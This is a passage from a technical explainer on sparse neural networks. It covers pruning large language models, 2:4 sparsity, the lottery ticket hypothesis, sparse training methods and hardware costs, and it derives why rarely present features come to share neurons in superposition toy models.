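Perplexity also understates the damage. When Jang and colleagues pruned the base version of Qwen3-8B to 70% sparsity, its perplexity rose from 6.9 to 9.0, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, fell from 88% to 28%. At 90% sparsity, accuracy was 2%. In one problem about a week's pay including five hours of overtime, the 70% sparse model calculated the overtime rate correctly but added it once instead of five times. Accuracy on open factual questions also fell, from 26% to 14% at 70% sparsity and 6% at 90%. Further training aimed at reasoning might restore some of the lost accuracy, but Jang and colleagues did not try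 it.

A pruned model is also not much better than a small dense one with about as many nonzero weights. Jang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 25.2 for OPT-1.3B with 90.5% of its weights deleted, and 27.6 for the dense OPT-125M, which has a similar number of nonzero weights. For a pair of Qwen2.5 models, the perplexities were 12.0 for the pruned model and 12.9 for the dense one.

These percentages normally count only the large matrices inside the transformer's layers, not the word vectors. In the LLaMA models, those matrices hold about 99% of the parameters, but the share can be much lower in small models with large vocabularies. The published tests at high sparsity cover mainly dense open models. Jang and colleagues do not establish whether their results extend to mixture-of-experts models.

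### 2:4 patterns

The results so far are all for unstructured pruning, which can delete any weight. Ordinary hardware gains little from scattered zeros without special software, so chip makers have built support for a stricter pattern called 2:4, in which at most two of every four consecutive weights entering a neuron may be nonzero. The sparsity is therefore at least 50%, and in practice exactly 50%. *LEAP* (2026) notes that each group of four allows six ways to choose which two weights to keep. Two neighbouring groups allow 36, whereas unstructured pruning can choose four of the eight weights in 70 ways.

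The restriction does more damage than unstructured pruning because several important weights may fall in the same group. Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, calculated that for normally distributed weights, keeping the two largest of every four discards 13.2% of the sum of squares, while deleting the smallest half without regard to groups discards 7.1%. Sun and colleagues found that SparseGPT lowered LLaMA-7B's average accuracy from 60.0% to 54.9% with unstructured 50% sparsity and to 50.6% with a 2:4 pattern. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) reported that 2:4 magnitude pruning raised a language model's perplexity from 6.4 to 231.

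Retraining recovers much of the loss, but perplexity is a poor measure of how much. Qin compared two versions of Llama-3.1-8B with 2:4 patterns, one retrained on 13 billion tokens and the other on 1 billion tokens of different text. Their perplexities were almost the same, 8.1 and 8.2, against 6.3 for the dense model. On 250 GSM8K problems, the model with the longer retraining solved 61%, the other solved 30%, and the dense model solved 60%. So a model can lose half its weights in a 2:4 pattern and keep its mathematical ability, as measured by this test, but only after a lot of retraining.

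The practical case for 2:4 sparsity has weakened. Qin found that storing weights at lower precision is faster and more accurate than 2:4 wherever the hardware supports it, and vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, dropped its 2:4 support in 2026. Unstructured sparsity has become more practical. With specialised software, Jang and colleagues' 95% sparse LLaMA-2-7B generated text 3.2 times as fast as the dense model and used about a sixth of the memory.

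### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Pruning raises the question of why to train the large network at all. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a randomly initialised dense network already contains a much smaller network that could have learned the task by itself. Let $\theta_0$ be the initial weights, and suppose the dense network reaches its lowest validation loss (loss on held-out data) after $j$ training steps, with test accuracy $a$. The hypothesis is that there is a mask $m$ of zeros and ones, with far fewer ones than the network has weights, such that a network trained from $m \odot \theta_0$ with the mask fixed reaches its lowest validation loss after $j' \le j$ steps, with test accuracy $a' \ge a$.

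To find such a subnetwork, a "winning ticket", they trained the dense network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values in $\theta_0$, and trained again. Repeating this in rounds worked better than deleting the same number of weights at once. In a small network for handwritten digits, they removed about 20% of the remaining weights per round. With 21% of its weights left, the subnetwork reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network, and with only 3.6% left it performed about as well as the full network.

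The initial values were crucial. When Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but drew new random weights, accuracy fell below the full network's when about 21% of the weights were left, whereas the winning ticket's accuracy did so only at 2.9%. Results were broadly similar for several image classifiers, with winning tickets at 10–20% of the original size or smaller, although deeper networks needed a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists efficiency and scalability as open problems.

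A winning ticket starts from the initial weights and is trained again, so its final weights can differ from those of the dense network. The hypothesis therefore doesn't claim that a small part of the trained dense network does all the computation while the rest is idle, though it is easy to misread that way. Frankle and Carbin also suggested that ordinary training finds and optimises a well-initialised subset of the weights, but they presented this as a separate, untested conjecture. The gradually pruned language models above are not winning tickets, because their surviving weights start from trained values.

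### What prunability shows

If a network performs equally well on some data after losing half its weights, those weights were jointly redundant for that data, but not necessarily for other data. After Qwen3-8B had 70% of its weights removed and was retrained, it did nearly as well as before on Wikipedia text but had lost about two thirds of its accuracy in school mathematics. Randrianantenaina and colleagues add that perplexity and multiple-choice tests do not measure calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) or whether pruning preserves safety behaviour.

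Redundant weights need not be close to zero. In the four-input example, the best weight to delete was the second largest, because another weight could compensate for its removal. What pruning shows about the original network depends on the method. Wanda doesn't change the remaining weights, so its success at 50% sparsity shows that the original network contains a sparse one that works almost as well. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights, so its success shows only that there is a good sparse network close to the original. A pruned network retrained on hundreds of millions of tokens is evidence of what a sparse network can learn from a good starting point, but much weaker evidence of what the original weights were doing. The remaining weights also need not be uniquely important, since quite different pruning rules lead to almost the same loss at 70% sparsity after retraining.

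Prunability is even weaker evidence about whether anyone can understand the network. Hassibi and Stork cut a network trained on a simple logical rule from 58 weights to 14 and judged that existing methods could recover the rule from the remaining weights. But in a language model, a neuron with 4,096 inputs still has about 410 after losing 90% of its incoming weights, and none of the pruning rules above favours neurons or connections with a single meaning. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether a pruned network can be understood, as some have done with vision models. Pruning whole units to find the circuit for one task is different, because damage to the network's other abilities is acceptable.

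## Training a network to use few weights

Pruning normally starts with a trained, dense network. The alternative is to push weights to zero during training, either by adding a penalty to the loss or by fixing the number of nonzero weights.

### Penalties on the size of weights

An L2 penalty adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i^2$ to the loss, and an L1 penalty adds $\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. In plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the penalties alone change a weight at each step as follows:

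$$\text{L2:}\;\; w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w \qquad\quad \text{L1:}\;\; w \leftarrow \mathrm{sign}(w)\,\max(|w|-\eta\lambda,\;0)$$

The L2 rule is weight decay, which shrinks the weight by a fixed percentage at each step. The L1 rule, known as soft thresholding, moves the weight toward zero by a fixed amount and stops at zero. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.001, the L1 rule takes a weight of 0.01 to exactly zero in ten steps. The L2 rule multiplies the weight by 0.999 at each step, which leaves 0.0099 after ten steps and 0.00000045 after 10,000. The L1 rule has to stop at zero because otherwise a weight of 0.0004 would alternate between −0.0006 and 0.0004.

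The weight's final value also depends on the rest of the loss. Suppose the rest of the loss is lowest at $w = a$, with a curvature of 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If $a$ is 0.05, the weight settles at 0.045 with the L2 penalty and at zero with the L1 penalty. If $a$ is 1, it settles at 0.91 with L2 and 0.90 with L1. The L1 penalty therefore produces zeros, but it also shrinks the weights that the network needs.

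An L0 penalty avoids this by adding the same amount $\lambda$ to the loss for every nonzero weight, whatever its size. Keeping the weight at $a$ instead of zero lowers the rest of the loss by $\tfrac12 a^2$, which is the saliency from Optimal Brain Damage. For $a = 1$, this reduction of 0.5 exceeds the penalty $\lambda = 0.1$, so the weight stays at exactly 1. For $a = 0.05$, the reduction is only 0.00125, so the weight goes to zero.

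### Random gates

The L0 penalty provides no useful gradient, because slightly changing a nonzero weight doesn't change the number of nonzero weights. Trying every combination of zero and nonzero weights is also infeasible, since $N$ weights allow $2^N$ combinations. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, made the problem smooth by multiplying each weight by a random gate $z_j$ and penalising the expected number of nonzero gates.

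Each gate has one trained parameter, $\log\alpha_j$. At every training step, the method draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha_j}{\beta}\right), \qquad z_j = \min\bigl(1,\ \max(0,\ s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma)\bigr)$$

The sigmoid function maps any number to one between 0 and 1 but never reaches either end. Louizos and colleagues set $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$, so the second formula stretches $s$ to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and then cuts off whatever lies outside 0 and 1. As a result, the gate is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. This is the hard concrete distribution. The constant $\beta$, which they set to 2/3, controls how strongly the values cluster at the two ends. For any given $u$, the gate varies continuously with $\log\alpha_j$, so gradient descent can train it together with the weights. The penalty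 is also smooth:

$$\lambda\sum_j P(z_j \neq 0) = \lambda\sum_j \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\log\alpha_j - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

After training, each random gate is replaced by the fixed value $1.2\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(\log\alpha_j) - 0.1$, again cut off at 0 and 1. A weight can then count as nonzero even if its gate was zero in most training steps. For example, a gate with $\log\alpha_j = -2$ is zero in 60% of training steps, but its final value is 0.04.

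Louizos and colleagues used one gate for all the weights of a neuron or image filter, so their experiments tested the removal of whole neurons and filters. In a network for classifying handwritten digits, the method kept 266 of the 784 inputs, 88 of the 300 neurons in the first hidden layer, and 33 of the 100 in the second, with an error rate of 1.8%.

### Fixing the number of nonzero weights

With a penalty, one has to find the $\lambda$ that gives the desired sparsity by trial and error. Other methods set the sparsity directly.

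Gradual magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights in stages while training continues. Zhu and Gupta (2017), in *To prune, or not to prune*, raised the sparsity from $s_i$ to $s_f$ along a cubic curve:

$$s(p) = s_f - (s_f - s_i)(1-p)^3$$

where $p$ is the share of the pruning period that has passed. On the way from 0% to 90%, the network is already 52% sparse after a quarter of the pruning period and 79% sparse halfway through. Pruning slows down towards the end, when few redundant weights remain. An image classifier that they pruned to 87.5% almost collapsed at one point but recovered nearly as fast with further training.

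Top-k projection applies a limit after every update. Let $T_k$ be the operation that keeps the $k$ largest weights by absolute size and sets the others to zero. Each step is then

$$w \leftarrow T_k(w + \Delta w)$$

where $\Delta w$ is the optimiser's usual update. Among all sets of weights with at most $k$ nonzero entries, this gives the one closest to $w + \Delta w$, because the squared distance is the sum of the squares of the deleted weights. A deleted weight restarts from zero, so it can return only if a single update makes it larger than the smallest surviving weight. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* uses this method, with a limit that tightens during training.

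*Top-KAST* (Jayakumar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) made it easier for weights to return to the network. The method stores a value for every weight but runs the network with only the largest ones. It computes gradients for those and for the next largest group, so a weight in that second group can grow over many steps until it enters the network. The full set of values can sit in the computer's main memory instead of on the GPU. Most changes in which weights are used happen early in training. In one run, only about 5% of the weights that started outside both groups ever entered the network.

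Sparse Evolutionary Training (SET) and RigL start with a random sparse network and never need a full set of weights. Every so often, they drop the smallest weights and add the same number of new connections. SET chooses the new connections at random. *Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2019) introduced RigL, which chooses those with the largest gradients. The gradient for a weight between an input and a neuron is the input's activation multiplied by the neuron's error signal, so RigL can compute it even for a missing connection. RigL's new weights start at zero, so they do not change the output at first. By default, RigL replaces 30% of the connections every 100 steps at the start and gradually reduces that share to zero about three quarters of the way through training.

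The table shows what each method needs in full during training. The optimiser state is the set of running averages that an optimiser such as Adam keeps for each weight. Adam keeps two per weight, so its state takes about twice as much memory as the weights.

| Method | Weights | Gradients | Optimiser state |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | full | full | full |
| L0 gates on single weights | full, plus one gate parameter each | full | full |
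| Gradual magnitude pruning | full at first, then fewer | full at first, then fewer | full at first, then fewer |
| Top-k projection | sparse after each step | full | full |
| SET | sparse | sparse | sparse |
| RigL | sparse | sparse, but full every 100 steps or so | sparse |

In practice, most implementations of the sparse methods store full-size arrays and multiply them by a mask of zeros and ones. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* that such implementations usually keep the optimiser state at full size too, which removes much of the memory saving.

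### Which methods work best

*The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) compares three methods in over 4,000 experiments: gradual magnitude pruning, L0 gates on single weights, and variational dropout, which trains a noise level for each weight and deletes the noisiest. On a translation transformer, the two more complicated methods did best at low and moderate sparsity, and magnitude pruning did best at high sparsity. Pruning also trained 1.24 times as fast as the L0 method. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, hundreds of runs with L0 gates either reached full accuracy with no weights set to zero or set weights to zero and did little better than guessing. Gale and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between the random gates used in training and the final gates is a likely complication. They did not test a plain L1 penalty.

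Methods that fix the number of nonzero weights rank differently on different networks. The table compares results at 90% sparsity for ResNet-50, from Evci and colleagues, and for a language model with 350 million parameters, from Xiao and colleagues. The pruning figure comes from Gale and colleagues' experiments.

| Method | ResNet-50 accuracy | Language model perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random connections | 65.8% | 27.4 |
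| SET | 69.6% | 29.0 |
| RigL | 72.0% | 29.9 |
| SET with Xiao and colleagues' changes | not tested | 25.9 |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | 73.9% | not tested |

The dense ResNet-50 reached 76.8% accuracy. Pruning used about five times as much computation as RigL, in theory. When Evci and colleagues trained with RigL for five times as many steps, it reached 75.7% and outperformed pruning. But RigL did not match pruning on a small language model that predicted text one character at a time.

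In the larger language model, moving connections during training worked worse than keeping a fixed random pattern. Xiao and colleagues traced this to Adam, which divides a running average of a weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Both averages start at zero for a new connection. With Adam's standard settings, its first gradient $g$ enters them as $0.1g$ and $0.001g^2$, so the first update is $0.1/\sqrt{0.001} \approx 3.2$ times the learning rate, however small the gradient. Updates to established weights are typically smaller than the learning rate. The loss therefore jumped after each round of new connections.

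To fix this, they corrected the averages for new connections, raised those connections' learning rate gradually over ten steps, and used a higher learning rate overall. With these changes, SET beat the fixed random pattern at every sparsity they tested. However, the comparison is not quite fair because the fixed pattern kept the ordinary learning rate. Without the higher rate, the corrected SET reached a perplexity of 27.7 at 90% sparsity, slightly worse than the fixed pattern, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from finding better connections.

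Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, compared 80 schedules for magnitude pruning while training language models, with final sparsities of 20–80%. Starting after 25% of the training computation and stopping after 75% gave close to the lowest loss. They also found that the loss depends on the average number of weights during training, $\bar N$, and the number of training tokens, $D$:

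$$L = \frac{A}{\bar N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where the other letters are constants fitted to the data ($\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unrelated to the gate parameters above). This is the standard formula for dense models with $\bar N$ in place of a constant number of weights. Suppose pruning takes a network from 100 million weights to 20 million and the average over training is 60 million. The formula predicts the same loss as for a dense model with 60 million weights trained on the same text, although the final network is a third of that size. The savings in training computation were only theoretical, because Jin and colleagues also used masks.

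Sparse training generally seems to work better with gradients for all the weights, including those set to zero. When Jayakumar and colleagues trained a language model with 80% sparsity, its perplexity was 19.8 with gradients for all the weights and 21.3 with gradients for only 40% of them, compared with 18.3 for the dense model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* likewise reports worse results from discarding part of Adam's running averages. Dense gradients take more time and memory during training but do no other harm for interpretability, since the final weights are just as sparse. These results don't show whether a limit or a penalty on the weights also reduces superposition.

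### Why scattered zeros save little time

A mask saves no arithmetic, because the chip still multiplies by every zero. It is hard to save time by skipping the zeros, because modern GPUs do most of their arithmetic in circuits designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that on Nvidia's H100 these circuits, called Tensor Cores, perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A program that uses the slower circuits would have to skip about 94% of the multiplications to break even, before counting the time it takes to locate the nonzero weights. In practice, according to the paper, this approach was faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

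Skipping whole blocks of zeros doesn't work when the zeros are scattered. If 99% of weights are zero at random positions, a 16-by-16 block still has a 92% chance of containing at least one nonzero weight.

Sparse weights can save time when a model processes one input at a time, as when it generates text for a single user. The chip then uses each weight only once after fetching it from memory, so fetching takes longer than arithmetic, and a list of the nonzero weights is quicker to fetch than the full matrix. In *Beyond Masked Sparsity*, Badour, van Keulen and Mocanu (2026) timed several programs on a consumer GPU with 95% sparse matrices and one input at a time. The table gives the times relative to dense multiplication.

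| Program | 500 × 500 weights | 5,000 × 5,000 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dense with a mask | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| cuSPARSE, Nvidia's standard sparse library | 12.5 | 8.9 |
| Sputnik | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| SNACK, the new program | 1.1 | 0.29 |

Even at 95% sparsity, computing with a large sparse matrix can be three times as fast as with a dense one or take nine times as long, depending on the software. Memory use also falls by less than the share of weights that are zero, because the program has to store the position of each nonzero weight. At 90% sparsity, Badour and colleagues' layer used 28% as much memory as a dense one, not 10%.

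Training is harder to speed up than using a finished model. Each layer needs three multiplications of about the same size per step: one to compute its output, one to pass the error signal back, and one to compute the gradients of its weights. Only the first two use the weights, so a method that needs all the gradients at every step, such as top-k projection, can save at most two thirds of this work.

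Regular patterns of sparsity suit the hardware better. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) explains that Tensor Cores with support for 2:4 sparsity skip half of the multiplications and run almost twice as fast. But the pattern has to run along the dimension the chip sums over. Backpropagation uses the transposed weight matrix, and *Compression Trinity* (2026) notes that the pattern then runs in the wrong direction. Another option is to keep or delete weights in blocks. Xiao and colleagues found that blocks of 32 raised the perplexity of a 90% sparse model with a billion parameters by only about one point.

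Chips designed for scattered zeros could narrow the gap but probably not close it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* argues that such a chip would need extra wiring to send any weight to any arithmetic unit, so it would have less room for arithmetic than a chip built for dense blocks.

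## Why rarely present features come to share neurons

Ordinary training doesn't limit the number of nonzero weights, but the number of neurons and the width of the residual stream are fixed. If there are more useful features than dimensions, the network has to drop some features or let them overlap. Elhage and colleagues studied this choice in 2022 with a toy model, a network small enough to inspect completely, in which they chose the features themselves.

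### The toy model

The input $x$ is a list of $n$ feature values. Each is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so $p$ is the feature's density. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to restore it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$, and the transposed matrix reads the features back. Written out, each output is

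$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j + b_i\Bigr)$$

where the sum is the interference from other features. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance $I_i$ that represents how useful the feature would be to a real network:

$$L = \sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The network can treat a feature in three ways. If $W_i$ is zero, the network has dropped the feature, and the best it can do is set the bias so that the output is always the feature's mean. If $W_i$ is at right angles to all the other directions, the feature has its own dimension. Otherwise, the feature shares dimensions with other features.

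Without the ReLU, the network keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest, however rare they are. Sharing neurons isn't worthwhile because each feature, whenever it is present, disturbs the outputs of the features it shares with. The ReLU removes much of this interference. If two features' directions point away from each other, one feature on its own pushes the other's output below zero, and the ReLU sets it to the correct value, zero. A slightly negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive interference too, though it also weakens the outputs of features that are present.

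A network with two dimensions for five features of unequal importance stores more of the features when they are present less often. When every feature is always present, the network gives the two most important a dimension each. When each feature is present 20% of the time, it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions and drops the fifth. At 10%, it stores all five in directions that form a pentagon.

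### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case is the earlier example, where one number stores the difference between two features, so their directions are opposite, $W = [1, -1]$. Suppose the features are equally important and the biases are zero. The outputs are then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. Errors occur only when both features are present, and each output is then too low by the smaller of the two values. For example, if $x_1$ is larger, the outputs are $x_1 - x_2$ and zero, so each is too low by $x_2$.

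The smaller of two uniform random numbers exceeds $t$ with probability $(1-t)^2$, so its probability density is $2(1-t)$ and its mean square is

$$\int_0^1 t^2\cdot 2(1-t)\,dt = \frac23 - \frac12 = \frac16$$

There are two such errors, and both features are present with probability $p^2$, so the expected loss is

$$L_{\text{share}} = p^2\cdot 2\cdot\frac16 = \frac{p^2}{3}$$

The alternative is to store the first feature exactly, with $W = [1, 0]$, and always guess the mean of the second, $p/2$. The loss is then the variance of the second feature. Its mean square is $p/3$, so

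$$L_{\text{drop}} = \frac p3 - \Bigl(\frac p2\Bigr)^2 = \frac p3 - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

Sharing a neuron gives a lower loss than dropping a feature when $p^2/3 < p/3 - p^2/4$, which simplifies to $p < 4/7$. At $p = 0.1$, the loss is 0.0033 with sharing and 0.0308 with dropping, a ratio of about nine. At $p = 0.01$, the ratio is about a hundred, because the loss from sharing falls with the square of the density, while the loss from dropping a feature falls only in proportion to the density.

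The same argument works at any width. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, start with a network that gives $m$ features a dimension each and add one more feature opposite an existing one. If the features are independent, the addition brings a gain of order $p$ and extra interference of order $p^2$, so when features are rare, representing more than $m$ of them is always better than stopping at $m$.

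The threshold of 4/7 is specific to the assumptions made here. For features that are always exactly 0 or 1, Shi and colleagues calculate a loss of $2p^2$ for sharing and $p$ for storing one feature and guessing zero for the other, which puts the threshold at 1/2. Guessing the other feature's mean instead of zero would lower the threshold to 1/3. A trained network can also shift the threshold a little by fine-tuning its weights and biases.

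Unequal importance makes sharing harder to justify. If the second feature has importance $I$, with $I$ at most 1, and the first has importance 1, sharing loses $(1+I)\,p^2/6$ and dropping the second feature loses $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$. Sharing then wins when

$$p < \frac{4I}{2+5I}$$

For a feature a tenth as important as its partner, the threshold falls from 0.57 to 0.16.

The calculation so far also assumes that the features occur independently. To drop this assumption, let $q$ be the probability that both are present, with their values still independent. Storing the features in opposite directions then gives a loss of $q/3$. A third arrangement, $W = [1/\sqrt2,\ 1/\sqrt2]$, stores only the average of the two features and has a loss of $p/3 - q/4$. The table gives the losses at $p = 0.1$.

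| Arrangement | Never together | Independent | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions | 0 | 0.0033 | 0.0333 |
| One stored, one guessed | 0.0308 | 0.0308 | 0.0308 |
| Average stored | 0.0333 | 0.0308 | 0.0083 |

Giving two features opposite directions causes no error if they never occur together, but it is the worst choice if they always do. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in somewhat larger toy models. After training, features that exclude each other ended up in opposite directions. Features that occur together ended up at right angles if the model had enough dimensions, side by side if it didn't, and merged into one if it had far too few.

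### Phase changes

The switch between arrangements can be abrupt. Elhage and colleagues varied the density and the second feature's importance in the two-feature model, training ten networks for each setting. The resulting map had fairly sharp borders between dropping the second feature, having both features share the only dimension, and giving that dimension to the second feature alone. It resembled the map they calculated by comparing the losses of the three arrangements. They call these switches phase changes, by analogy with freezing and boiling. But in a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath solved the two-feature case without biases exactly and found that the best weights sometimes move smoothly from one arrangement to another.

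In larger toy models, the less important features begin to share first and the most important ones last. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) found the same order in a model with a different loss. According to Shi and colleagues, sharing is optimal in that model only if the kurtosis of the feature values is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Rare features easily meet this condition. A feature that is either 0 or 1 has a kurtosis above 3 at any density below 0.21, and at a density of 0.02 its kurtosis is 48.

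A network's width also affects how many features it represents. Guo and colleagues trained toy models with 10,000 identical features, of which 50 were present on average. In narrow networks the features still split into two groups, one with directions of normal length and one with directions of length close to zero. As width increased, the first group grew steadily until it included every feature. If $E$ of $n$ features are present on average, the width at which this happens is roughly proportional to $E\log(n/E)$. Even the narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions, so a network can have superposition while also dropping features.

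If all features become rarer, sharing neurons does less harm and the network stores more features. But if one feature is much rarer than the others, the network drops it first. Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features in the pentagon progressively rarer. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement became two opposite pairs, without the rare feature. This is probably because its neighbours in the pentagon interfere with its output even when it is absent, which is often, while storing it helps only when it is present.

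How much sharing occurs depends on training as well as on the data. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) kept the data fixed and changed only the weight decay. With strong weight decay, the toy model stored about as many features as it had dimensions. With little or none, it stored nearly all the features. Short training can also make features seem to share dimensions. In the first set of runs in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), 82% of features seemed to share at a density of 0.01, even though the network had 20 dimensions for 20 features. Rare features had appeared in too few training batches for the network to finish learning them.

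### Later theory of feature geometry

The pentagon and the opposite pairs belong to a larger family of shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature with its own dimension has $D_i = 1$, and each feature in an opposite pair has $D_i = 1/2$. With equally important and equally rare features, the values clustered at a few fractions, including 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspected that such neat geometry was partly peculiar to the toy model.

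*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) explains why the shapes occur. In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features, the values of $D_i$ added up to almost exactly the number of dimensions. The paper proves that if the sum is exact, the features divide into groups that occupy mutually perpendicular subspaces, so features interfere only within their own group. The triangles and pentagons are such groups. But Ivanov and colleagues have checked the sum only in toy models.

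Correlations between features have a larger effect on how the network arranges them. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of network on real text. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding very common ones such as prepositions, and each feature was 1 if its word occurred in a passage and 0 otherwise. Related words ended up in clusters instead of pointing away from each other, and the months of the year formed a circle, as they do in real language models. "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas" because the two often occur together. "Beatles" was almost impossible to reconstruct on its own, but the other words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it.

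So interference can carry useful information, much as storing the average was the best choice for two features that always occur together. The ReLU and negative biases still suppress "Beatles" in passages that seem likely to contain it but don't, so both mechanisms operate in the same network. Prieto and colleagues found that clusters were most pronounced in narrow networks and in those trained with weight decay. Language models are usually trained with weight decay, so the regular shapes that independent features form are probably a poor guide to how language models arrange their features. Weights are also harder to interpret, because a connection that arises only from overlapping directions is not necessarily noise.

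### Computing with shared neurons

The hidden layer of the basic toy model has no nonlinearity, so it only stores features and has no neurons in the strict sense. To test whether a network can also compute with shared neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained one to output the absolute value of each feature:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x), \qquad y' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2h + b), \qquad \text{target } y_i = |x_i|$$

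Features that were present now took values between −1 and 1. Because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, two neurons can compute the absolute value of one feature exactly. The network had 100 features and 40 neurons, so it could compute 20 features without sharing neurons. Importance fell as $0.8^i$, so the first 20 features accounted for about 99% of the total importance.

At densities of 1 and 0.3, every neuron was monosemantic. At 0.1, a few were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.03, a small number were highly polysemantic, representing many features of low importance. More neurons became highly polysemantic as density fell further, and at 0.001 all 40 were. The network still computed useful approximations of the absolute values.

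At intermediate densities, many neurons had one large weight for a main feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would come almost entirely from its main feature, and its weaker ones from a mixture of features. Researchers have observed the same pattern in language models. Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations can therefore make it seem more specific to one feature than it is.

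Some neurons were shared unequally between features. In one pattern, a neuron receives feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −1/2, and connects to output A with weight 1/2 and to output B with weight 2. Each feature reaches its own output at the right strength, since the product of its input and output weights has size 1. But A also reaches output B with strength 4, while B reaches output A with strength of only 1/4. A second neuron then suppresses output B when A would interfere with it. The second neuron's weights serve to cancel interference, although the task itself involves no connection between A and B.

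### The imitated larger network

The absolute-value task illustrates Elhage and colleagues' conjecture that dense networks noisily simulate larger sparse ones. The larger network has 200 neurons, two for each feature, and each neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight. Only 400 of its 40,000 weights are nonzero, which is 99% sparsity. The actual network has 40 neurons and 8,000 weights, few of which are zero because the features share neurons heavily. In this example, superposition reduces the number of neurons but not the number of nonzero weights. It also creates small effective connections, or virtual weights, between unrelated features.

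Elhage and colleagues argue that a network with superposition may perform as well as a much larger one without it, but that this is an advantage only if the amount of computation depends on the total number of neurons. If inactive neurons required no computation, for example, sharing neurons would probably not be optimal.

Mathematical work has since put limits on the size of the imitated network. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs dense networks of width $d$ that compute sparse logical circuits of width about $d^{1.5}$, using extra layers to remove accumulated errors. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of tasks, $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features. This is far below the number of nearly perpendicular directions available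 for storage, which grows exponentially with $n$. With 10,000 neurons, ignoring constants and logarithms, the construction gives a million features and the upper limit is 100 million. Neither result shows that ordinary training finds such solutions.

The toy model receives the features as its inputs, but nobody has a list of a language model's true features, their densities or their importance, so nobody can write down the larger network and compare. Elhage and colleagues relied on indirect evidence. In InceptionV1, for instance, polysemantic neurons are more common in later layers, where features are presumably more specific and therefore rarer. This fits the toy model, but polysemantic neurons can also form when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which random starting weights happened to favour the same neuron for several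 features, and regularisation or noise then kept those features on it.

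## How shared neurons fill the weights with interference

Features that share dimensions also share weights. In the absolute-value network, this created small effective connections between unrelated features. Transformers have the same problem on a larger scale, because their layers pass almost everything to each other through the residual stream.

### Virtual weights

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues introduced virtual weights to describe the direct connection between two layers of a transformer. The earlier layer writes to the residual stream through a matrix $W_O$, and the later layer reads from the stream through a matrix $W_I$. Because the stream is a sum, the virtual weights between the layers are the product $W_I W_O$, apart from some rescaling. Similarly, if one feature writes the direction $d$ to the stream and another reads along the direction $e$, the virtual weight between them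 is the dot product $e\cdot d$.

The toy model from the previous section also has virtual weights. Its two steps combine into

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ux + b), \qquad U = W^\top W$$

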